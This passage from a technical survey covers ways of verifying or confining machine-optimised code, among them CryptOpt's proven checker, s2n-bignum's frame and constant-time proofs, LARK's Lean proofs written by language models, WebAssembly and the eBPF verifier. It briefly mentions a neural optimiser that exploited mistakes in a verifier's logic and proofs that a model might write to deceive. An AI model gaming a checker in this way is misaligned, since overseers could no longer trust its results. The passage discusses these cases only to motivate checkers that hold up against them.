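Because some programs have undefined behaviour, a validator requires the new code to match the old only where the old code's behaviour is defined. In C, for example, signed integer overflow is undefined, and a compiler may assume that it never happens. For non-negative signed integers, a validator could therefore accept the replacement of (a + b) / 2 with the formula that uses AND and XOR, since the two differ only when the sum overflows. It would have to reject the opposite replacement, because (a + b) / 2 is undefined for some inputs whose average the other formula computes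 correctly.

Alive2 checks loops only up to a fixed number of iterations. Its verdicts also depend on a large solver and on the translation from LLVM's intermediate language into formulas, neither of which has been proved correct. Because it works on the intermediate language, it does not check the later steps that produce machine instructions. Thomas Sewell and colleagues covered those steps in 2013 for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. They translated the compiled kernel back into a form that they could prove equivalent to its C code, which already had a correctness proof. Translation validation can therefore handle far more than short arithmetic routines, although seL4's machine code did not come from a random search.

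### CryptOpt's search

*CryptOpt*, by Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, combines random search with a checker that has itself been proved correct. It optimises the arithmetic that elliptic-curve cryptography does modulo large primes such as 2²⁵⁵ − 19. Numbers of this size occupy several 64-bit registers, so a single multiplication takes about 170 instructions.

The reference program comes from Fiat Cryptography, a compiler that turns a general method of arithmetic and a particular prime into a simple program. Its developers proved in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, that these programs compute the right mathematical function. This avoids the problem in the averaging example, where the reference program was wrong. The programs are also easy to analyse, because they have no branches and assign each variable only once.

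CryptOpt then searches for a fast translation into x86 instructions.

1. It generates 20 translations at random. For each operation it picks one of several suitable instructions, and it picks an order in which every value is ready before another operation needs it.
2. It changes each translation 1,000 times, either by moving an operation to another permitted place or by choosing a different instruction for it.
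3. After each change, it runs the old and new versions many times on the processor, in random order, and compares the median times. It keeps the new version if it is at least as fast.
4. It continues with the best of the 20 for another 180,000 changes.

Running the code on the processor avoids the errors of timing formulas such as White's, but it is slow. Optimising 18 functions (a multiplication and a squaring for each of nine primes) took between 36 and 70 hours per machine.

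### A checker with its own proof

The search is supposed to make only changes that preserve the program's meaning, but its own code could have bugs. Kuepper and colleagues therefore check the final result against the Fiat Cryptography program.

Their checker first runs both programs with symbols in place of numbers. After each instruction, it records an expression for every register, processor flag and memory cell that the instruction changed. Flags are single bits that record facts such as whether an addition produced a carry. The checker then stores the expressions in a graph, where those it has found to be equal share a node.

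For example, the reference program may calculate (p + q) + r where the optimised code calculates (q + r) + p. The checker treats each as a sum of three terms and sorts the terms into a fixed order. Both sums become the same list, so they receive the same node. The checker also applies other rules, such as removing additions of zero or using the fact that adding two small numbers produces no carry. If every output of the optimised code leads to the same node as the corresponding output of the reference program, the checker accepts the code.

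This checker rejects a candidate if its rules cannot bring both programs into the same form. Unlike a solver, it does not look for an input on which the programs differ, so a rejected candidate may still be correct. It also rejects any code that contains a jump, and it requires every memory address to be at a fixed distance from the stack pointer or from an address passed to the function.

These limits cause little trouble because the developers designed the search and the checker together. The search makes only changes that the checker's rules can recognise, so valid candidates should pass. Kuepper's group reports that they always pass in normal operation, and that failures may appear during the search's development.

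The checker has a correctness proof in Rocq. According to the theorem, any assembly code the checker accepts puts the right values in the output arrays, for all permitted inputs and starting states of the x86 model. The theorem also includes a frame condition, which limits changes to the rest of memory. The search, the graph and the rewriting rules do not appear in the theorem's statement, so nobody has to trust them.

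The proof still relies on assumptions that it does not check, which are called its trust boundary. These include the correctness of Rocq, of the model of the x86 instructions, and of the step that turns the proven checker into a runnable program. The proof would have failed because of a mistake in the checker's logic like those that Shypula's network exploited, but not because of a mistake in the model of an instruction.

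### How much faster the proven code is

Across the 18 functions and eight types of processor, CryptOpt's code ran on average 1.42 times as fast as code from GCC 11.3 and 1.19 times as fast as code from Clang 14, another widely used compiler. The table gives averages over the eight processors for six of the multiplications.

| Multiplication for | Instructions | Time to check | Speed relative to Clang | Speed relative to GCC |
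|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poly1305 | 76 | 0.07 s | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Curve25519 | 170 | 0.29 s | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| P-256 | 204 | 1.07 s | 1.27 | 1.79 |
| Curve448 | 588 | 3.02 s | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| P-384 | 710 | 29.09 s | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| SIKEp434 | 986 | 315.23 s | 1.30 | 1.70 |

For Curve448, GCC's code was faster. Kuepper's group suspects that a single small change to such a long function affects running time too little for the search to measure.

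The figures also depend on the compiler version. CryptOpt's project page compares against GCC 12 and Clang 15, and its speedup over GCC for P-256 multiplication is 2.61 instead of 1.79. Part of such a speedup reflects how badly a particular compiler handles the code.

The gain was much smaller against code that experts had optimised by hand. When Kuepper's group put CryptOpt's functions into two versions of OpenSSL's Curve25519 code, the time for a complete operation fell from 543,000 to 539,000 processor cycles in one version but rose from 463,000 to 478,000 in the other. For the curve that Bitcoin uses, the proven code took 545,000 cycles, compared with 561,000 for the Bitcoin library's handwritten assembly and 545,000 for its ordinary C version.

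CryptOpt found an even faster version for Bitcoin's curve, at 538,000 cycles, by starting from the library's own C code. This version has no proof, because the C code had none and the checker lacked features that a proof would have needed. The proved version is about 1 per cent slower.

### Which of this code people use

Kuepper's group reports that all major web browsers contain code generated by Fiat Cryptography. The Linux kernel also has a version for Curve25519, which its header describes as machine-generated and formally verified, but "tweaked" afterwards for use in the kernel. This is C code that an ordinary compiler translates, so neither CryptOpt's search nor its checker was used on it.

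CryptOpt's own output has a narrower use. According to its project page, Google's cryptography library, BoringSSL, includes CryptOpt's Curve25519 code with slight manual changes, needed because BoringSSL requires one register to point to the stack. BoringSSL's *Add saturated X25519 for x86_64+ADX running Linux* (2023) fits this description. It adds assembly code for multiplication and squaring, which the library uses only on x86 processors with certain extra instructions. It made the main Curve25519 operation 31 per cent faster.

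The search accounts for only part of this gain. The new code stores each number in four 64-bit pieces, whereas the library's previous code used five smaller ones, and this alone changes the number of multiplications needed. A later change, BoringSSL's *Use ADX asm for Curve25519 base-point multiplication*, made key generation and signing about 25 to 27 per cent faster.

The squaring routine shows why a reader would struggle to check such code. It sets a register to −3 and then adds 1 to it at three widely separated points. No instruction calculates with the intermediate values −2 and −1. Each increment clears the processor's overflow flag without changing its carry flag, so that two chains of additions can run side by side. After the third increment, the register contains 0, which later instructions use as a constant. Someone who deleted the first two increments as useless would break the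 routine, but the checker tracks the flags as it does any other value.

The proof covers only the exact code given to the checker, so even a small manual change, such as saving one more register, requires a new run. That run would take less than a second. BoringSSL's change includes tests that the two functions follow the x86 rules for calling functions, but its description does not mention a new proof.

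Other cases are less certain. CryptOpt's project page lists a proposed change to Bitcoin's library, which is not evidence that the library adopted it. Erbsen (2023), in *Add table-independent x86+adx asm for P-256*, added assembly for another curve to BoringSSL, but the page does not list it among CryptOpt's uses.

### Proof as a fitness function

Adam Chlipala, one of CryptOpt's developers, argues from the project that formal proof can serve as a new kind of fitness function. In nature, an animal's fitness can take its whole life to become clear. Tests are quicker but cover only some situations, while a proof can also be checked quickly and covers every situation the specification describes.

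If this is right, it no longer matters where candidates come from. A language model could propose rewrites that nobody understands, and a proven checker would accept only correct ones. People who distrust whoever ran the search could check the proof themselves. Chlipala suggests adding a language model to CryptOpt in this way, and says he knows of no one who has tried it.

CryptOpt's fitness function is running time, and its checker examines only the final result. That check removes the need to trust the search for anything the theorem covers, but it does not test whether proof can guide a search. Checking every change would often be too slow. At the speeds in the table, 200,000 checks would take about 16 hours for Curve25519 multiplication and about two years for SIKEp434. A system could save time by checking only the faster candidates.

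A proof also provides little guidance for the search, because a candidate that is almost right fails in the same way as a hopeless one. This is why STOKE counts wrong bits. In practice, tests and timings would probably guide the search, and people could use only candidates that had been proved equivalent to the original. This keeps the main benefit Chlipala describes, because a wrong candidate that passed through a gap in the tests would fail the proof.

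Chlipala warns that if the specification does not match what people want, a proof can leave them worse off, because the proof gives them a false sense of security. The risk is small for multiplication modulo a prime, which has a short and undisputed definition. It is larger for most other software, where the only precise description of what a program should do is often the program itself, including its mistakes.

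### Beyond straight-line arithmetic

CryptOpt's method relies on properties that most programs lack. Its checker does not accept jumps, so it cannot handle a loop unless somebody writes out every iteration. It also needs fixed memory addresses. If a program calculates addresses from its input, two of them may refer to the same cell, and the checker would have to determine when a write through one changes the value read through the other.

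The checker sorts the terms of a sum, but the order of floating-point additions affects rounding, so this rule would be false for most GPU kernels. A checker could require exactly the same order of operations, but it would then reject many useful optimisations. It could instead treat numbers as exact, as LARK does, and leave rounding to tests.

Longer code is also harder to check. The code for SIKEp434 multiplication was only about five times as long as the code for P-256 multiplication, but it took almost 300 times as long to check. Other factors also matter, since the code for Curve448 multiplication was nearly three times as long as the P-256 code and took only three times as long to check.

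Shypula's experiment is the best evidence here on ordinary functions, because it used code from open-source projects that included branches and loops. A proven checker would have prevented the errors caused by the verifiers' own logic, but it would not have extended the proofs beyond the first few iterations of a loop unless it could also align the loops.

The search could supply an alignment with each candidate, stating which iterations correspond and how the variables relate. The checker would then only have to verify this statement, which is far easier than discovering it. A wrong statement could cause a correct candidate to fail, but a sound checker would still not accept an incorrect one. This approach would suit a language model better than a search that only makes random changes, because the model can propose an explanation together with the code.

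## Proving what the code leaves unchanged and what it does not leak

Suppose a routine adds two 32-byte numbers and stores the sum in a 32-byte buffer. A search finds a faster version that also writes the final carry, a 0 or 1, to the byte after the buffer. Both versions give the right sum for every input, so a checker that compares only the sums accepts the new one. But the extra byte may be part of another variable, which then has the wrong value.

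A test with a guard region would catch this write, because the byte lies next to the buffer. A proof can rule out stray writes anywhere in memory, for every permitted input, but only if the theorem also states what the code must leave unchanged.

### The frame condition

AWS Labs' *s2n-bignum* is Amazon's library of large-number arithmetic for cryptography. It consists of assembly code for ARM and x86 processors, and its functions come with proofs in HOL Light, a proof assistant. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, explain the form of these theorems:

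ensures(P, Q, F).

Here P and Q are sets of machine states. A state comprises the contents of all memory, registers and flags, together with the address of the next instruction. The code may start in any state in P and has to finish in a state in Q. F, the frame condition, limits how the final state may differ from the initial one. The theorem holds if, from every state s in P, the code reaches after a finite number of steps a state s′ with

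s′ ∈ Q and (s, s′) ∈ F.

F can take the form MAYCHANGE(L), where L is a list of registers, flags and memory bytes. Anything not on the list must have the same value in s and s′.

For the addition routine, P places the code and the two numbers x and y at known addresses. Q requires the buffer to contain (x + y) mod 2²⁵⁶, and L contains the buffer's 32 bytes and the registers and flags that the routine uses. The byte after the buffer is not in L. If that byte is 7 at the start, the faster version changes it to 0 or 1, so the pair (s, s′) is not in F and no proof exists. Whoever wrote L did not have to think of this byte or of the routine's own instructions, which are also in memory and which a routine could otherwise overwrite.

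The frame condition compares only the initial and final states, so a routine may change a byte and restore it before it finishes. That is harmless unless another thread reads the byte in between. The frame condition also does not restrict reads. In *The Last Mile*, Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2019) covered reads with a separate analysis of Poly1305, an algorithm that computes a 16-byte tag from a message and a secret key so that the receiver can detect changes to the message. They proved that memory is the same after the run as before, apart from the tag. An automatic analyser then found that the code could read or write only the tag, the 32-byte key and the message.

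The theorem has to hold even where the processor's behaviour is not fixed. After an x86 multiplication, for example, the sign flag may be 0 or 1. Mazzucato's group describes three instructions that square a number, copy the sign flag into another register and multiply the two. On a chip that always set the flag to 1, every test would return the square. The model allows both values, so the strongest provable statement is that the result is the square or 0. If the model leaves such behaviour open, a proof cannot rely on the peculiarities of one chip, as Thompson's circuit did.

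### Properties of two runs

A frame condition limits what the code changes but not how long it takes to run. Mazzucato and colleagues illustrate the difference with two programs that compare a secret key with a block of data. Both work backwards from the last element and return 1 if all the elements match and 0 otherwise.

The early-exit program stops at the first mismatch, while the full-length program always continues to the end. The full-length program XORs each pair of elements, which gives 0 only if they are equal, and collects any 1 bits in a register. If the register is still 0 at the end, the program returns 1.

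The results are the same for every input, but the early-exit program leaks the key through its running time, like a password check that stops at the first wrong character. An attacker who can measure that time needs at most 16 · 256 = 4,096 guesses to find a 16-byte key. Without the timing, the attacker might have to try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

A search that starts from the full-length program and rewards speed could well find the early-exit program, which is functionally equivalent and, because it uses fewer registers, also satisfies the frame condition. If the reference program is correct and has no timing leak, an equivalence proof shows that the optimised program is also correct, but the optimised program may still have a timing leak.

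A timing leak can be detected only by comparing runs. For example, the code might take 40 cycles with one key and 60 with another. The requirement therefore has to relate two runs with the same public inputs and different secrets.

Cycle counts vary between processors, so the model records a list of events instead. Each time the code reads or writes memory, the list gains an entry with the address and the number of bytes. Each branch adds an entry with its position and destination. Code is constant-time if, for any two initial states s₀ and s₁ in P,

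public(s₀) = public(s₁) implies events(s₀′) = events(s₁′),

where s₀′ and s₁′ are the corresponding final states.

In this example, the early-exit program has blocks of one element. The key is at address 10, and the data element, which is 0, is at address 20.

| Event | Key element is 0 | Key element is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch if the blocks are empty | Not taken | Not taken |
| Read the key | Address 10 | Address 10 |
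| Read the data | Address 20 | Address 20 |
| Branch if the elements differ | Not taken | Taken |
| Branch back for the next element | Not taken | Does not occur |

The lists differ even though the public inputs are the same, so the program is not constant-time. The full-length program has no branch that depends on a comparison. For both keys, its list contains the branch for empty blocks, the two reads and the branch for the next element.

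### How to prove constant-time behaviour

One method is to reason about both runs together. The other is to write a formula that gives the event list from the public inputs alone, then prove that every run produces that list. Any two runs with the same public inputs therefore produce the same list. For the full-length program with n elements, the formula gives one branch followed by n repetitions of two reads and a branch.

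Proving the formula requires reasoning about only one run, so Mazzucato's group could combine this proof with the correctness proof. For a 16-instruction routine that copies large numbers, the correctness proof alone took 180 lines and the combined proof took 277. For a 1,033-instruction routine that finds inverses modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, the combined proof took 2,633 lines instead of 2,303, an increase of 14 per cent. Most of the extra lines defined the event list, which the researchers had to write by hand and which contains 90 memory accesses. Since late 2025, the library has included constant-time proofs as well as correctness proofs.

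Almeida's group had already proved the same kind of property for Poly1305 with little manual work, but their proof applied to the program before compilation. A separate proof showed that the compiler preserves what the program computes. For timing, they had only an informal argument and a formal result about many of the compiler's steps that nobody had yet connected to the compiler itself. Mazzucato and colleagues avoid this gap by working directly on machine code.

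Equal event lists guarantee equal running times only if nothing else affects the time. On many processors, for instance, division takes longer for some numbers than for others. The model used for the case studies assigns no result to such instructions, which should prevent a proof of any code that contains them. Processors also execute instructions speculatively, before it is clear whether the program needs them. The model does not represent this, and Mazzucato and colleagues leave it to future work.

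### Slow routines that vouch for fast ones

Some operations in s2n-bignum have a slow version that is easy to verify and a fast version that is not. Amazon's engineers prove that the slow version computes the right mathematical function, then prove that the fast version is equivalent to it. Together, the two proofs give an ensures theorem for the fast version, with its own frame condition.

At the time of the 2025 paper, the library had 615 routines with 1,013 proved functional properties. The proofs took 860,000 lines, or about 1,400 per routine. The equivalence proofs covered 15 pairs of routines and took another 19,000 lines. The optimised arithmetic for three standard elliptic curves ran up to 38 per cent faster, and the curve operations built on it ran up to 23 per cent faster.

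Automatic tools produced much of the fast code. One replaced ordinary multiplications with vector instructions, because the target processor has only one unit for ordinary multiplication and this was causing delays. Another, SLOTHY, reordered the instructions, using a solver to find the fastest order according to a model of how long instructions take. A third removed unnecessary memory accesses.

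Of these tools, SLOTHY is the most similar to the searches in earlier sections, since it looks for the best-scoring arrangement of instructions. But it reorders instructions while preserving their dependencies, and the other tools apply known replacements, so a person can say which part of the fast version corresponds to which part of the slow one. The results do not show that the method would work on code from an unrestricted search, where nobody may know the correspondence.

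The proofs use this knowledge directly. For reordered code, a proof procedure runs the slow version with symbols in place of numbers and stores the expression that each instruction produces. It then runs the fast version the same way, using a table that gives each instruction's position in the slow version, and proves that the expressions match. An optimiser that moves instructions could presumably produce this table itself. For local changes, the procedure needs a list of line ranges, each marked as changed or identical.

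People still had to define which parts of the state must agree at the start and end of each pair of routines and, for difficult cases, supply extra theorems about bit operations. Montgomery reduction, a method for arithmetic with a large modulus, needed a series of equivalence proofs, one after each stage of optimisation. The framework can express a wide range of properties but is less automated as a result.

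The definition of what must agree at the end has to ignore the routine's own part of the stack, where the two versions may leave different data, so that unnecessary writes can be removed. But this would also let an optimiser remove an instruction that erases a copy of a key from the stack, since no later instruction in the routine reads the erased bytes. The frame condition would not rule this out, because it allows the stack to change, and neither would the event list, because it records addresses but not values. A theorem could exclude the leftover key by requiring the stack to end in the same state for any two keys, but someone has to think to include that requirement.

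### Letting language models write the proofs

People cannot write 1,400 lines of proof per routine fast enough to keep up with a system that generates new code every few minutes. LARK, the system by Zhang and colleagues that checks GPU kernels against PyTorch programs, uses language models for most of this work. The models write proofs in Lean, another proof assistant, which checks every step mechanically. A proof that is mistaken, or even written to deceive, fails the check, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

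A correct proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement, so LARK generates the theorem from the task before any language model starts on the proof. It also relies on a general proof that the theorem's starting conditions can all hold at once, because a theorem with contradictory conditions would be true of every kernel.

The process has six steps.

1. Before any kernel arrives, experts review and fix the machine model and the meaning of each operation. An automatic test compares each operation with a real GPU on random values. This revealed that the definition of one approximate exponential was eˣ, whereas the GPU computes 2ˣ.
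2. A fixed translator converts the kernel into a form that Lean can use. A formatter turns the result back into text, which must match the original byte for byte.
3. LARK proves that the kernel has no data races. It generates most of these proofs itself and calls on a language model only where that fails.
4. A language model divides the kernel into segments and turns repeated instructions into loops. It then proves that the segmented version does exactly the same as the original.
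5. A language model proves that the segments together compute the function defined by the PyTorch program.
6. Lean combines the proofs into one theorem about the whole kernel.

Segments help because one proof by induction can cover every iteration of a loop. Without them, the language model has to prove the same facts again at each position in the code. When Zhang's group left out the segments for one complex kernel, the proof used 29 per cent more input, but for two short kernels the proof without segments used less.

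### The missing barrier

The matrix multiplication kernel with the missing barrier shows why race freedom comes before the other proofs. Each group of 32 threads computes one tile of the result. The matrices are too large for the GPU's fast shared memory, so the threads work through them in 16 slabs. In each round they copy a slab into shared memory, read it back, multiply the numbers and add the products to a running total. The next round reuses the same shared memory cells.

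If thread 3 finishes reading early, it can return to the start of the loop and write a number from the second slab into cell 40 before thread 9 has read that cell. Thread 9 then reads a number from the wrong slab, so its part of the total is wrong. A barrier at the end of each round prevents this.

LARK divides the run into phases that begin and end at barriers. Let W(j) be the set of cells that thread j writes during a phase and R(k) the set that thread k reads. For every phase and every two different threads, LARK has to prove that

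W(j) ∩ W(k) = ∅ and W(j) ∩ R(k) = ∅.

Without the barrier, threads can read one slab and write the next in the same phase. Cell 40 is then in both W(3) and R(9), so the proof fails, and LARK reports two threads and a cell where they collide. The barrier puts the read and the write in different phases, so the kernel passes.

The rest of the proof depends on this result. Considering every possible order of thousands of threads would be impractical, so LARK's model runs the threads of a phase one after another. Any other order gives the same output as long as the threads share no data within the phase. If they do share data, a theorem about the model could be true while the real GPU computes something else.

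### What LARK proved

Zhang and colleagues tested LARK on the KernelCraft benchmark, which has 12 tasks with a single operation and five that combine several. Every language model had to verify the same kernels.

| Language model | Single operations, PTX | Single operations, CUDA | Single operations, HIP | Combined operations, PTX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 1 of 5 |
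| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 6 of 12 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Not tested |
| Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 5 of 5 |

CUDA and PTX are languages for NVIDIA's GPUs, and HIP is a language for AMD's. PTX is close to machine instructions. The choice of language made little difference. The failures happened when models ran out of attempts or money, so a missing proof is not evidence that a kernel is faulty.

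Zhang's group concludes that formal verification keeps pace with generation, which may be true for finished kernels but is unlikely to be true for every candidate in a search. GLM 5.3 cost about $73 for each kernel it proved. AsmEvo tried about 138 candidates per kernel, so proving them all at that price would cost about $10,000 per kernel. A search would have to select candidates with tests and leave the proof until the end.

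In another trial, the group introduced 42 small errors into proved kernels, for example by removing a barrier or altering a loop bound. LARK rejected all 42. Since a wrong kernel should have no proof, this mainly tests whether the model and the translator work as intended, and it found no fault in them.

The group also checked ten kernels from published libraries, and nine passed. The tenth, the llm.c softmax kernel with the harmless data race, failed because LARK rejects every data race. It passed after a one-line change made each thread read only its own cell.

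These theorems apply to adapted versions of the library kernels, not to the published code. The researchers rewrote each kernel in a form that LARK accepts, and in nine of the ten this also changed some of what the code does. In several kernels, 64-bit indices became 32-bit ones, which can matter for very large arrays. Another kernel multiplies by 4-bit weights, but its adapted version uses 16-bit weights and omits the conversion, so the theorem does not cover that step. Zhang and colleagues list all of these changes. Anyone who wants to rely on the published kernels would have to check that the differences don't matter for their use.

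### What the theorem leaves out

LARK's theorem treats numbers as exact, so it would not rule out the formula in GPT-5.5's variance kernel, which is mathematically correct but inaccurate on a GPU. LARK also runs a numerical test alongside the proof, and only that test provides evidence about rounding errors.

The theorem also lacks a frame condition, and its model has unlimited memory, so a GPU version of the addition routine that writes the extra byte could satisfy it. A frame condition like those in s2n-bignum would rule out that write even with unlimited memory, because the extra cell would end with a different value.

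The theorem does limit how other memory can affect the result, because the output must be right for every initial state that contains the given inputs, whatever the other cells contain. A kernel that gives the right answer only when a neighbouring cell is zero therefore cannot be proved correct.

### Reading a proof by its trust boundary

"Verified" can describe very different guarantees. To know what a proof rules out, a reader needs the exact theorem and the unchecked assumptions it relies on.

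| | s2n-bignum | Almeida's Poly1305 | LARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Right for all permitted inputs | Right for all permitted inputs | Right for all permitted inputs in exact arithmetic |
| Other memory | Unchanged unless listed | Unchanged | No claim |
| Branches and addresses independent of secrets | Covered by separate or combined proofs | Proved before compilation | No claim |
| Data races | Model has a single thread | Model has a single thread | None |
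| Main assumptions | Models of ARM and x86 instructions; the core of HOL Light | The proof tools; the models of the source language and x86 instructions | The GPU model; the Lean version of the PyTorch program; Lean itself |

An assumption is less worrying if many proofs share it and people can test it separately. The instruction models in s2n-bignum support hundreds of theorems, so people have many chances to notice an error in a common instruction. An error is more likely to go unnoticed in LARK's Lean version of a PyTorch program, which language models help to write and no proof covers. The evidence for it is a comparison with PyTorch on random inputs, so if it is wrong in a rare case, a kernel with the same error can pass verification.

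LARK also relies on a published theorem that race-free phases give the same result in any order. Nobody has proved this theorem in Lean for LARK's model, but it goes back to Richard Lipton's work in 1975 and applies to every kernel. A reader can check it once, whereas assumptions about particular kernels would have to be checked for each one. The main strength of LARK's design is that it avoids such assumptions.

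Some security proofs deliberately leave out certain leaks, and readers can easily overlook this. Arranz-Olmos, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM*, proved that a compiler preserves the correctness and security of code for exchanging secret keys, which the messaging app Signal uses. The attacker in their theorem can submit messages and see the replies, but cannot observe timing or any other side effect of the computation. The theorem would therefore hold even if the compiled code leaked the key through its running time. They state this limit and say that they trust the compiler's preprocessor and printer, the x86 model, the core of the proof assistant, and another compiler that builds the tool.

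The starting conditions are also part of the trust boundary. If a program calls the addition routine with an output buffer that overlaps one of the input numbers, the routine may overwrite digits it has not yet read. A theorem whose precondition excludes overlap remains true, but its guarantee does not apply to that call. The formal theorems in s2n-bignum include all such conditions, but programmers usually work from the library's C header file, where the conditions may not be obvious. No complete machine-checked link connects that file to the theorems.

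## Limiting what unread code can do

Confinement lets people use code without proving that it is correct. The system restricts what the code can reach, which makes some kinds of damage impossible whatever the code computes, though it can still return a wrong answer. The restriction works the same way for code from any source, and a checker can enforce it without knowing what the code is for.

### Masking every address

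Robert Wahbe and colleagues described software fault isolation in 1993. It keeps code inside one region of memory by adding instructions before each access. Suppose the region has 2²⁴ bytes (16 megabytes) and starts at address S, a multiple of 2²⁴. Before every write to an address a, the code computes

a′ = S + (a mod 2²⁴)

and writes to a′ instead. If a was already in the region, a′ equals a and nothing changes. Otherwise the write lands somewhere in the region anyway. It may ruin the program's own data, but nobody else's. The calculation is cheap, because taking a number modulo 2²⁴ just means keeping its lowest 24 bits.

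A program could get around this by jumping to the write, past the instructions that adjust the address. Native Client, which Google built to run compiled programs in its browser, prevented such jumps by dividing code into 32-byte blocks. No instruction could cross a block boundary, and every computed jump first cleared the lowest five bits of its target, so it could land only at the start of a block. The adjustment and the access it protected had to be in the same block, so no computed jump could land between them.

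A checker can confirm all this by reading the binary once from start to end. It checks that an adjustment comes before each access, that jumps with fixed targets lead to permitted places, and that there are no forbidden instructions, such as direct calls to the operating system. A candidate fails if the search has deleted the adjustments to save time. The check needs no loop alignments or reference program. Decoding x86 instructions correctly is still intricate, so Greg Morrisett and colleagues wrote a smaller checker for Native Client in 2012 and proved it correct in Coq.

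### Confinement in WebAssembly

WebAssembly, a code format that all major browsers can run, builds the restriction into its instructions. A program's memory is an array of bytes, and its addresses are positions in that array, so it cannot refer to anything outside it. If the program tries to access a position beyond the end of the array, it stops. Many implementations do this check with almost no extra running time by reserving so much address space after the array that no 32-bit position can reach past the reserved space. The processor then reports any access to the unused part.

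Jumps are just as limited. A branch can lead only to the start or end of a block that encloses it. A call to a computed destination goes through a table of functions and fails if the function has the wrong type. Return addresses are not in the array, so the program cannot overwrite them. A validator checks the types and branches in a single pass before anything runs. The program can affect the outside world only through functions that its host provides.

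There is no such protection inside the array. The addition routine that writes its carry to the byte after the buffer would still corrupt a neighbouring variable of the same program. Ruling that out requires either a frame condition or separate programs with separate memories.

Cabrera Arteaga and colleagues optimised 12 WebAssembly programs with Souper. Eight became smaller, but the median reduction across all 12 was only 0.33 per cent. Souper's solver checked each replacement, but the group could compare the outputs of only seven programs because the other five lacked functions they needed to run. A browser would limit what those five could do as tightly as it would the other seven, even though the group had not been able to run them.

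These limits all depend on the software that translates WebAssembly into machine code. If that software omits a check, the machine code can access memory outside the array even though the WebAssembly program could not.

### Code that arrives with a proof

Adjusting addresses slows every memory access. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the producer instead proves once, before the code runs, that it is safe.

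1. The user of the code publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory the code may read and write.
2. The producer sends the code together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's checker goes through the code and derives a formula that can be true only if every step is permitted.
4. The checker confirms that the proof really proves this formula. If so, the code runs without further checks.

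If an instruction reads element i of an array with n elements, the formula includes the requirement that 0 ≤ i < n at that point. The proof takes two short steps if i cannot be negative and the code checks i against n just before the read, leaving the loop if i ≥ n. If an optimiser has removed that check, the producer can complete the proof only by finding another reason why i stays below n.

Nobody has to trust the producer. Altering the code in transit usually makes the proof invalid, and if the proof still fits, the altered code is safe too. The theorem doesn't cover whether the answers are right, so it is much easier to prove than those in s2n-bignum. Necula and Lee first applied the method to packet filters, small programs that select which network packets an operating system passes on. They wrote the filters in machine code by hand to make them fast.

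### How the Linux kernel checks small programs

Linux also runs packet filters inside its kernel, the core of the operating system, but does not require a proof. Users write small programs in eBPF, a simple instruction set, and the kernel's verifier analyses each one before loading it. An accepted program runs with the kernel's privileges and without run-time checks.

The verifier follows each path through the program and records which values each register could hold. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the simple example of a register that holds a number from 5 to 15. If the program takes a branch for numbers above 10, the verifier narrows the range to 11 to 15 on that branch. When the program later uses the register as a position in an array, the verifier accepts the access only if every value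 in the range is a valid position. The verifier also records what kind of memory each pointer refers to. It rejects any program that it cannot show to be safe, including many safe ones.

### K2's search

eBPF programs run on every packet that reaches some large networks, so small gains in speed are valuable. K2, described by Xu, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing*, adapts STOKE's random search to eBPF. Ordinary optimisation often produces code that the verifier rejects, so K2 includes safety in the score:

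cost = α · error + β · performance + γ · safety.

The error term combines test results with a solver's check of whether the candidate is equivalent to the original. The performance term counts instructions or adds up their typical running times. The safety term is 0 for a safe candidate and very large for an unsafe one. K2's search can still pass through unsafe candidates, as STOKE's passes through incorrect ones.

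K2 checks safety with its own rules, which overlap with the kernel's. For example, it allows no loops, and it uses a solver to check whether any input could make the candidate read or write outside the memory it may use. If the solver finds such an input, it becomes a new test, as in STOKE. The kernel's verifier can reject a program but doesn't produce an input that shows the fault. At the end, K2 loads its best programs into the kernel and drops any that the verifier rejects.

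K2 produced versions with 6 to 26 per cent fewer instructions than the Clang compiler's best on 19 programs from the Linux kernel, Facebook, the networking project Cilium and a research system. Finding the smallest version took 22 minutes on average, excluding one 1,771-instruction program that took almost two days. Throughput rose by 0 to 4.75 per cent. The delay per packet fell by 4 to 12 per cent at low load. It fell by up to 55 per cent at a load slightly too high for Clang's version to handle, where packets were waiting in a queue.

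K2's users have two separate protections. If K2's equivalence formulas were wrong, a program might drop the wrong packets, but the kernel's verifier would still check its memory accesses. If the verifier wrongly treated a bounds check as unnecessary, K2 still could not remove the check as long as some input triggers it, because removing it would change the program's behaviour.

### Correct code that the verifier refuses

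The verifier also rejects some correct optimisations. Two neighbouring one-byte writes of zero have the same effect as one two-byte write, but the verifier rejects the two-byte write if it goes to an odd address on the stack. It also rejects code that stores the constant 0 directly, instead of first putting it in a register, when the pointer refers to the structure that holds the program's input.

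Xu's group added more of the kernel's rules to K2 whenever a program failed to load. All 38 programs they finally loaded passed, so the additions worked for that kernel. Later kernels may have other rules, and the group expects to keep adding them.

The verifier rejects some programs because its ranges are too coarse. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* by Sun (2025), a set of proposed changes to Linux, gives an example. A program takes a random number and reduces it to its sign, which gives 0 or −1. A bitwise AND with −134 turns this into 0 or −134. If the result is negative and equal to −136, the program reads a register that it never set. That read cannot happen, since the only possible negative value is −134. But the verifier records only a range and a few known bits, and −136 fits both, so it rejects the program.

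Sun's remedy is a form of proof-carrying code. When the verifier cannot prove that a path through the program is safe, it records exactly what the program computed on that path and sends the user a formula to prove. A solver on the user's side finds the proof, which has 715 steps in this example. The kernel checks each step and then continues verification. The checker has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for solvers of this kind. With these proofs, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected, and even the largest proof took only about three seconds to check.

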